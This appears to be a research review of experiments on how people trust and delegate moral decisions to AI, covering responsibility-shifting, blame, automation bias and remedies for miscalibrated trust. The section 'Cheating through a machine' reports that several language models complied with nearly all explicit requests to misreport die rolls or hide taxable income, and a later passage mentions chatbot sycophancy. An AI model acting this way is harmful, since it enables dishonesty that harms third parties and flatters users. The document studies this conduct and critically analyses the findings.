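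Hüholt and Szech report an odds ratio of 0.60 and describe delegation to AI as 40% less likely when the decision is hypothetical. Their table shows a much smaller fall, from 29.74% to 25.92%, a relative drop of about 13%. Making the decision hypothetical multiplied the odds of delegating to the AI by 0.83 and the odds of delegating to a person by 1.375, and the reported 0.60 is the first figure divided by the second.

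More than half of this difference came from people becoming less willing to delegate to a person when the decision was real. The researchers hadn't expected that. If people only wanted to escape responsibility, a real decision should have made both the AI and the person more attractive as delegates. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel they should decide themselves if a human is going to decide, whereas an AI seems like a different way of deciding and so gives them an excuse.

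Another result in Study 1 fits less well with the idea that people delegate to escape responsibility. Some participants had to choose which donation to destroy instead of which to make. The researchers expected this to feel worse and so to increase delegation, especially to the AI, but 16.24% delegated to the AI in this version and 17.73% in the ordinary one. The two versions had the same consequences for the children, so participants may not have felt that destroying a donation was a heavier responsibility.

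The change in beliefs is the most direct evidence that convenience affects trust. Learning that their decision was real gave participants no new information about the AI, yet those who could use the AI rated its moral capability 0.18 points higher. They also rated its capacity to feel slightly higher, but not its capacity to think and plan. These changes were small (d = 0.17 for capability), and the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale.

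Participants who could delegate to the AI may have thought harder about it because they had a real decision to make, and some may have honestly concluded that it was better than they had assumed. People who could only delegate to a person had no reason to think about the AI, which would explain why their ratings didn't change. Participants also gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have raised their opinion of the AI to justify the choice they had already made. An experimenter could separate these explanations by paying people for accurate predictions of what the AI would choose. People who had thought carefully should keep their high opinion when a mistake would cost them money, while those who believed what suited them might lower theirs.

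The reasons people gave for delegating also depended on whether the decision was real. In Study 2, people who delegated a hypothetical decision were more likely to say they wanted to hand over responsibility, while those who delegated a real one more often said the AI would decide better. People may find it easier to admit to avoiding responsibility when the decision isn't real. When Freisinger and Schneider interviewed people for a 2024 study of a fictional decision about layoffs, the main reason interviewees gave for delegating to AI was relief from responsibility.

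### Cheating through a machine

People can also use a machine to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly, but anyone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

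Some participants made the reports themselves. Others instructed a machine to make them, using one of three kinds of interface.

| Who reported, and how | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reporting every roll correctly | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Telling it to report each number unchanged | 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Choosing the accurate set of examples out of three | 50% |
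| A machine pursuing a goal | Setting a dial to "maximize accuracy" instead of towards "maximize profit" | 15% |

In Study 1, participants in the machine groups had to delegate. In Study 2, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The honesty rates among those who delegated were almost the same in both studies.

To cheat with rules, a participant has to tell the machine to report a one as a six. With the dial, she only has to set a preference for profit, and the machine produces the false report. Köbis and colleagues think people cheat more when they don't have to ask for it explicitly, because they can still see themselves as honest. Participants' answers to questions about moral emotions such as guilt showed no clear pattern, so the evidence for this explanation is behavioral.

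The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they compared the reported numbers instead, so the vaguer interfaces did increase cheating. But some of the drop from 50% to 15% may be due to the number of dishonest settings available.

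Because these two studies had no human delegates, they show the effect of vague instructions but not the effect of delegating to a machine instead of a person. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked for more from the chatbot. In Study 4, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended the chatbot to declare slightly less of their income than the human (82.9% against 85.0%).

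The humans and the chatbots differed much more in how they responded to these instructions. When the instructions asked for complete cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Across the two tasks, people complied with only about 25 to 40% of such requests, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. In the tax task, people and GPT-4 both declared all the income in 35% of cases, but people often compromised by hiding only part of it (39%), which GPT-4 seldom did (4%).

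A manager who wants her staff to cheat usually has to find someone willing, and a refusal may make her reconsider. A compliant machine removes that obstacle, even if her request is no worse than before. The four models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply more or less often. Warnings against dishonesty reduced compliance, but they worked best on GPT-4, the oldest of the four.

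The people who turned the dial towards profit expected the machine to inflate their earnings, and it did, so they weren't necessarily trusting it too much. They were dishonest, whereas a person who persuades herself that an AI is a wise judge of charities is mistaken.

### Leaving an error alone because it pays

A supervisor can benefit from a machine's wrongdoing without having asked for it. *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments in which people who could correct a machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. When the machine could correct people's decisions, they decided much as they did when another human could correct them.

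Suppose a benefits program makes 100 errors of $100 each, half of them overpayments and half underpayments. Its supervisor has a budget to protect, so she corrects 40 of the overpayments but only 10 of the underpayments. This halves the number of errors, but the original errors canceled out, while the remaining ones leave claimants underpaid by a net $3,000. Training her about automation bias would not help, because she already notices the errors.

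Krügel and colleagues conclude that it would be better for humans to decide and machines to correct them. A machine has no budget to protect, so it wouldn't have a human supervisor's temptation to let profitable errors stand. But an agency that profits from those errors would still have an incentive to keep them, and could choose or configure a machine that doesn't correct them.

### Whether other people accept the excuse

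Someone who gives a decision to a machine to avoid blame needs other people to accept the excuse. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether they do, using a 2019 laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether to let their own answers or a delegate's determine if another person received a bonus. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the participants did. People said in advance how they would adjust the decision-maker's pay for each possible outcome, by up to €4 in either direction.

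Decision-makers in the machine group received an average of €0.85 when their own answers failed and significantly more, €1.30, when the algorithm failed. In the human group, they received €0.73 for their own failure and €0.83 for a human delegate's, but the difference was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may help people evade punishment.

Feier and colleagues' results are weak evidence that machines provide a better excuse than people do. Delegating to the algorithm earned an extra €0.44 after a failure, and delegating to a human earned an extra €0.10, but they don't report whether these amounts differed significantly. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that they didn't (p is about 0.2). People were also rewarded on average even when they failed, so unsuccessful delegators received a larger reward rather than a smaller punishment.

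Participants don't seem to have used the algorithm to escape responsibility. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to the human, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had made more mistakes on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which makes sense if they wanted the other person to get the bonus.

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found the opposite reaction. When a task affected others, observers judged people more critically for delegating it to a machine than to a human, and people were reluctant to use the machine. The two results may be compatible, because an observer can disapprove of handing someone else's interests to a machine and still be lenient when the machine fails. Gogoll and Uhl also used a mathematical task, which Feier and colleagues avoided because people might not believe an algorithm could get it wrong.

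When people follow advice instead of delegating, AI advice seems to excuse them about as much as human advice does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Before choosing, some read advice from GPT-4 or a person that recommended one of the options. The researchers then let 633 Americans punish the decision-makers. Each could spend up to 20 points of their own money per decision-maker, and every point spent took three from the decision-maker.

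| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment, human adviser | Points spent on punishment, AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

People spent 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it. The punishment did not differ significantly depending on whether the advice came from a human or an AI. For selfish advice, the estimates were precise enough that a difference of more than about a third of a point is unlikely.

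However, when participants divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, they gave the selfish decision-maker slightly more if the adviser was an AI (about 64 out of 100, compared with 62). Leib and colleagues treat this as an exploratory result that needs replication. Participants could punish only the decision-maker, so they may have paid little attention to the adviser when deciding how much to spend on punishment.

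Even after punishment, selfish decision-makers kept more points than generous ones. A selfish decision-maker who had followed an AI's advice kept about 87 of 100 points on average, while a generous one who had received no advice kept about 54 of 60. Real institutions can be stricter. Leib and colleagues mention courts that have fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on advice from AI.

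People may also delegate to feel less responsible, whatever others think. In Hüholt and Szech's Study 2, people who delegated to a person rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who kept the decision, and people who delegated to the AI rated theirs about one point lower. But people who already feel less responsible may be more likely to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating made anyone feel less responsible.

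Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found no such advantage for machines. Participants divided money together with either another human or a machine, and the kind of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt. Sharing a decision may provide less relief than giving it away, since the person still takes part. Together, these experiments suggest that an AI can reduce blame and perhaps guilt, but not that it does so reliably better than another person.

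### When convenience raises trust

Wanting to avoid a decision isn't a bias in itself. A doctor who must choose between two patients she has known for years may be right to let someone else decide. She may also hand the decision to an AI system she admits she knows nothing about. People can then criticise her for avoiding her duty, but not for misplaced trust.

Her trust is unwarranted if she thinks better of the machine because she wants it to make the decision. It fails the self-interest check described earlier, although she gains relief rather than money. In Hüholt and Szech's experiment, the AI was equally good at choosing charities whether or not the donation was real. If people rated it higher when the donation was real because they found the choice a burden, their additional trust was unwarranted. This would be true even if the AI had been excellent, because in Jacovi and colleagues'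 account, trust is warranted only if the AI's quality causes it.

People may also apply a different standard to themselves than to others when they share blame with an AI. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2024 study in which Dong and Bocian found that people gave an AI more responsibility for wrongdoing it shared with them than with somebody else. Even if people know more about their own case than a stranger's, that seems unlikely to explain why the AI should be more responsible whenever they are the ones who benefit.

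When an AI makes good decisions, it is harder to notice that someone is using it to escape responsibility. Suppose a hospital manager doesn't want to be responsible for choosing which of two wards to close, so she leaves the choice to a program that makes such decisions better than she does. Patients benefit, and nobody has reason to question her judgement. If the hospital later replaces the program with a worse one, she will want to avoid the next decision just as much, and she may think just as highly of the new program.

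## What brings trust closer to what is warranted

A hospital can often get its managers to follow a program's recommendations more, but patients will benefit only if the program is good enough. Suppose each case has two options, one of them right, and a manager accepts 60% of the program's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Training then raises both rates to 80%. If the program is right in 80 of 100 cases, before training she accepts 48 right recommendations and rejects eight wrong ones, so she makes 56 correct decisions. After training, she makes 68. If the program is right in only 40 cases, the same training lowers her total from 48 to 44.

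| Recommendations she accepts | Correct decisions if the program is right in 80 of 100 cases | Correct decisions if it is right in 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of right ones, 60% of wrong ones | 56 | 48 |
| 80% of right ones, 80% of wrong ones | 68 | 44 |
| 80% of right ones, 40% of wrong ones | 76 | 68 |

The training raised her trust but did not make her better at telling good recommendations from bad. Raising her trust can be worthwhile if she trusts a good program too little, but someone first has to know that the program is good. A remedy improves calibration from case to case only if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right recommendations and how often she accepts wrong ones, as in the last row. The rates themselves matter as well as the gap. If she accepted 90% of the right recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones, the gap would be wider than before the training,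 but with the worse program she would decide correctly in only 45 cases.

Researchers can measure the gap between actual and warranted trust only when they know the right answers, so most have tested remedies on tasks with no moral content.

### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a laboratory to predict how well real high school students had done on a maths test, and offered to pay them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged and 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

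A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. When participants couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. That share was 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was five, and 68% when it was two. Those who could make changes also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model and it predicted better than they did.

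This remedy works by making people more willing to accept the model's forecasts. A change of two percentiles can correct only a little of an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so participants seem to have wanted some control rather than the power to correct serious mistakes. They would probably have found the same control just as reassuring with a bad model. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more likely to think the model forecast better than they did, though permission to adjust a model is no evidence of its quality. A caseworker who could change each benefit award by 2% might accept a program's decisions more readily but still be unable to reverse a wrongful cut.

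Much of the research on algorithm aversion aims to make algorithms more acceptable, as Bigman and Gray tried to do with a surgical computer. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people used the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55.

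These figures measure acceptance, not accuracy. Capogrosso and colleagues say the most promising approaches include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither would help a person notice a wrong recommendation. Describing a parole decision as a calculation could even hide the question of what a prisoner deserves, and that question is a good reason to want a person involved.

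### Explanations

An explanation seems more likely to help, because a person can check whether it makes sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

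On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made no significant difference (88%). On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the manager's training. But on the book reviews, people did better with the explanation when the AI was wrong.

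Bansal and colleagues also tried adding the argument for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers. Their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, which can happen when people have good reason to doubt an answer but don't know the right one.

Landes and colleagues' results suggest that people given moral advice respond to absurd reasons but not much to good ones. An explanation may therefore protect people from advice with an obviously bad argument, but it offers less protection when a language model writes a plausible argument for a bad verdict.

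### Making people decide first

People may also follow wrong advice because they see it before they have thought about the question. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think first. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

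The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Participant had to decide first, wait or ask |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% |
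| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% |

The stricter designs widened the gap between how often participants followed right and wrong suggestions from about 8 percentage points to about 19. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants did much better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but slightly worse on the rest. If the AI had been wrong half the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have found the right ingredient in about 47% of meals with the stricter designs and 40% with the ordinary one. Making people think first therefore helps most when the AI is often wrong.

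Even with the stricter designs, people did worse on the meals that the AI got wrong than participants who worked without any AI, who found the right ingredient in 49% of those meals. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than a short delay.

Participants found the stricter designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred might therefore choose the one that let the most mistakes through.

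In moral tasks, people who decide before seeing an AI's advice still often change their minds after seeing it, as they did in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation and in Wolff's research. Neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

Even if writing down a first answer doesn't make people resist advice, it gives them a record of what they thought before the advice. Many participants in the footbridge experiment were wrong about what they would have thought without ChatGPT's advice, and a written answer would have shown them their mistake.

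### Making people answer for their decisions

A person who expects to defend a decision has a reason to check it. In another study published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes in identifying targets, except among those whom the researchers had made accountable. The accountable students may have checked the worse aid more carefully, though the sample was small. The setting was military, but the students only searched a display and did not have to decide whether anyone should die.

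Accountability doesn't always help. It made no significant difference to the airline pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied, possibly because pilots feel responsible for their flights anyway.

Trust also depends on which mistakes people are held accountable for. A parole board member who is held accountable only for harmful releases has a reason to accept every high risk score and doubt every low one, however accurate the scores are. To make her accountable for accuracy, the board would have to find some way to count needless detentions too.

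An agency can also hold a caseworker accountable for how she reached a decision instead of how it turned out. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared accountability for method with accountability for results among more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament, which didn't involve AI. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for method. When people disagree about the right moral decision, an agency can't hold a caseworker accountable for getting it right. It can still ask which documents she read and why she accepted the program's recommendation, but the tournament suggests that this kind of accountability is less effective.

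### Feedback on reliability

People need evidence of a machine's reliability to trust it appropriately, but knowing that it sometimes fails may not be enough. In the flight simulator study of automation bias, the computer gave correct instructions 94% of the time, and participants thought it was right about 82% of the time. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka says that they still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the other instruments were always right. They already trusted the computer too little on average, and trusting it even less wouldn't have told them when to look at the instruments.

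Participants who had the computer responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't, so ignoring it would have been no better.

Feedback would be more useful if it showed people where a machine tends to fail. Suppose a benefits program is right in 90 of 100 cases, and eight of its ten mistakes are among the 20 claimants who have two jobs. A caseworker has time to check 20 files and notices three quarters of the mistakes in the files she checks. If she picks files at random, she will correct 1.5 mistakes on average. If she knows where the mistakes are concentrated and checks the claimants with two jobs, she will correct six.

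People adjust how much they rely on an AI in response to feedback, though sometimes crudely. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether they had been right. One person who judged book reviews stopped taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers, while another, who judged beer reviews, began following it every time after getting several answers wrong on their own. The AI was right 84% of the time in both tasks. In a sample of participants' own accounts, 30% mostly ignored the AI on the book reviews, but only 11% did on the logic questions, where it was right 65% of the time. Ignoring the less accurate AI less often may still be reasonable, because an AI is most useful on questions that a person would otherwise get wrong. Everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show how much difference the feedback made.

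Evidence about an AI's past moral advice seems to have less effect. People kept following the language model in Landes and colleagues' study after it had given bad advice, just as they followed the algorithm that imitated criminals. However, nobody told the language model's users its early advice was bad. Telling them might work better, as long as people with different values would recognise the fault.

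### People and machines together

One way to guard against misplaced trust is to have a person and an AI work together, so that each can correct the other. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which include most of the moral decisions that psychologists have studied.

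Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. A person who knows little about a subject may be unable to tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

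Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, which includes chatbots, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments measured how well the AI did alone. The estimates for old and new systems are too imprecise to show that this second gap has grown.

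The newer analysis also links explanations with larger improvements over people working alone, which the 2024 analysis did not. This could mean that language models give better explanations. But people who accept more advice will also improve whenever the AI is better than they are, so the link doesn't show that explanations help them spot mistakes. AI agents searched for, read and coded the papers for the newer analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

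Neither analysis proves that a machine should make moral decisions alone when it performs better than a person. The comparison included only experiments that scored the person and the AI on the same measure, which rules out questions where people disagree about what counts as a good answer. If a community wants an accountable person to decide who gets parole, the useful comparison is between that person's decisions with and without the machine. In the experiments, people usually did better with AI than without it, although the risk score in Dane County didn't improve the judge's bail decisions.

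People and generative AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea of letting a machine predict how long a donated kidney would last while a committee weighs the patients' competing claims.

### Letting the machine check the person

In most of these experiments, the machine made a recommendation and the person made the final decision. Krügel and colleagues instead favoured having the person decide and the machine check for mistakes.

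Suppose again that a person would be right in 70 of 100 cases and a machine in 80, and that their mistakes are independent. Both would be right in 56 cases, and they would disagree in 38, of which the machine would be right in 24 and the person in 14. The person decides every case, and the machine flags the disagreements. If she ignores the flags, she is right in 70 cases. If she always defers to the machine, she is right in 80, but then the machine is in effect deciding. To do better than the machine, she has to settle more than 24 of the disagreements correctly. If she settles 30 correctly, she is right in 86 cases.

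This arrangement has two advantages over supervision. She can spend her time on 38 cases instead of 100, and if she does nothing, a human decision stands instead of a machine's. But the machine won't flag the six cases in which both are wrong. If both learned from the same biased records, there will be more such cases.

Reversing the roles also doesn't ensure that she weighs the machine's objections well. She may dismiss them because she is confident, or give in because overruling the machine would be harder to defend. The experiments by Krügel and colleagues didn't show how well people judge such objections.

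### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Nobody can give people feedback on accuracy when a moral question has no agreed answer. Krügel and colleagues suggest improving digital literacy, meaning people's understanding of how AI systems work, but their experiments didn't test whether this helps.

People can still get feedback on an adviser's consistency. A chatbot could show a user its answers to ten versions of her question that differ only in wording. If it recommended a care home for her father in five and advised against it in the other five, she would know to give its advice little weight. Myers and Everett's participants distrusted inconsistency when they could see it, which is some reason to expect this to work. However, a consistent adviser can still have terrible values.

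A user can also test a chatbot for sycophancy. After describing an argument with her sister, she can describe it again as though she were the sister. Many people aren't honest enough to do this during an argument, so the test may work best if the software runs it automatically.

Testing these remedies requires a way to recognise overtrust when there is no agreed right answer. In *Overtrust in Algorithms*, Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner (2023) proposed checking whether people follow advice that goes against their own intuition. In their planned experiment, a player decides whether to hand money to a partner, who may keep it or return some. The player knows how the partner behaved previously and receives one piece of advice from either an expert or a language model. A group without advice shows what people would usually do with the same information. Schreck and colleagues would treat following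 strongly counterintuitive advice as a sign of overtrust, because players have no experience suggesting that the advice is better than their own judgement.

That measure could count open-mindedness as overtrust. Good moral advice is sometimes surprising, and a person who never followed surprising advice could never learn from it. An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving everyone the same recommendation but putting a serious flaw in some versions, such as a false claim about the facts or an argument that contradicts itself. People with different values could agree that those versions deserve less trust. A remedy would then succeed if it made people less willing to follow the flawed advice but no less willing to follow the sound advice.
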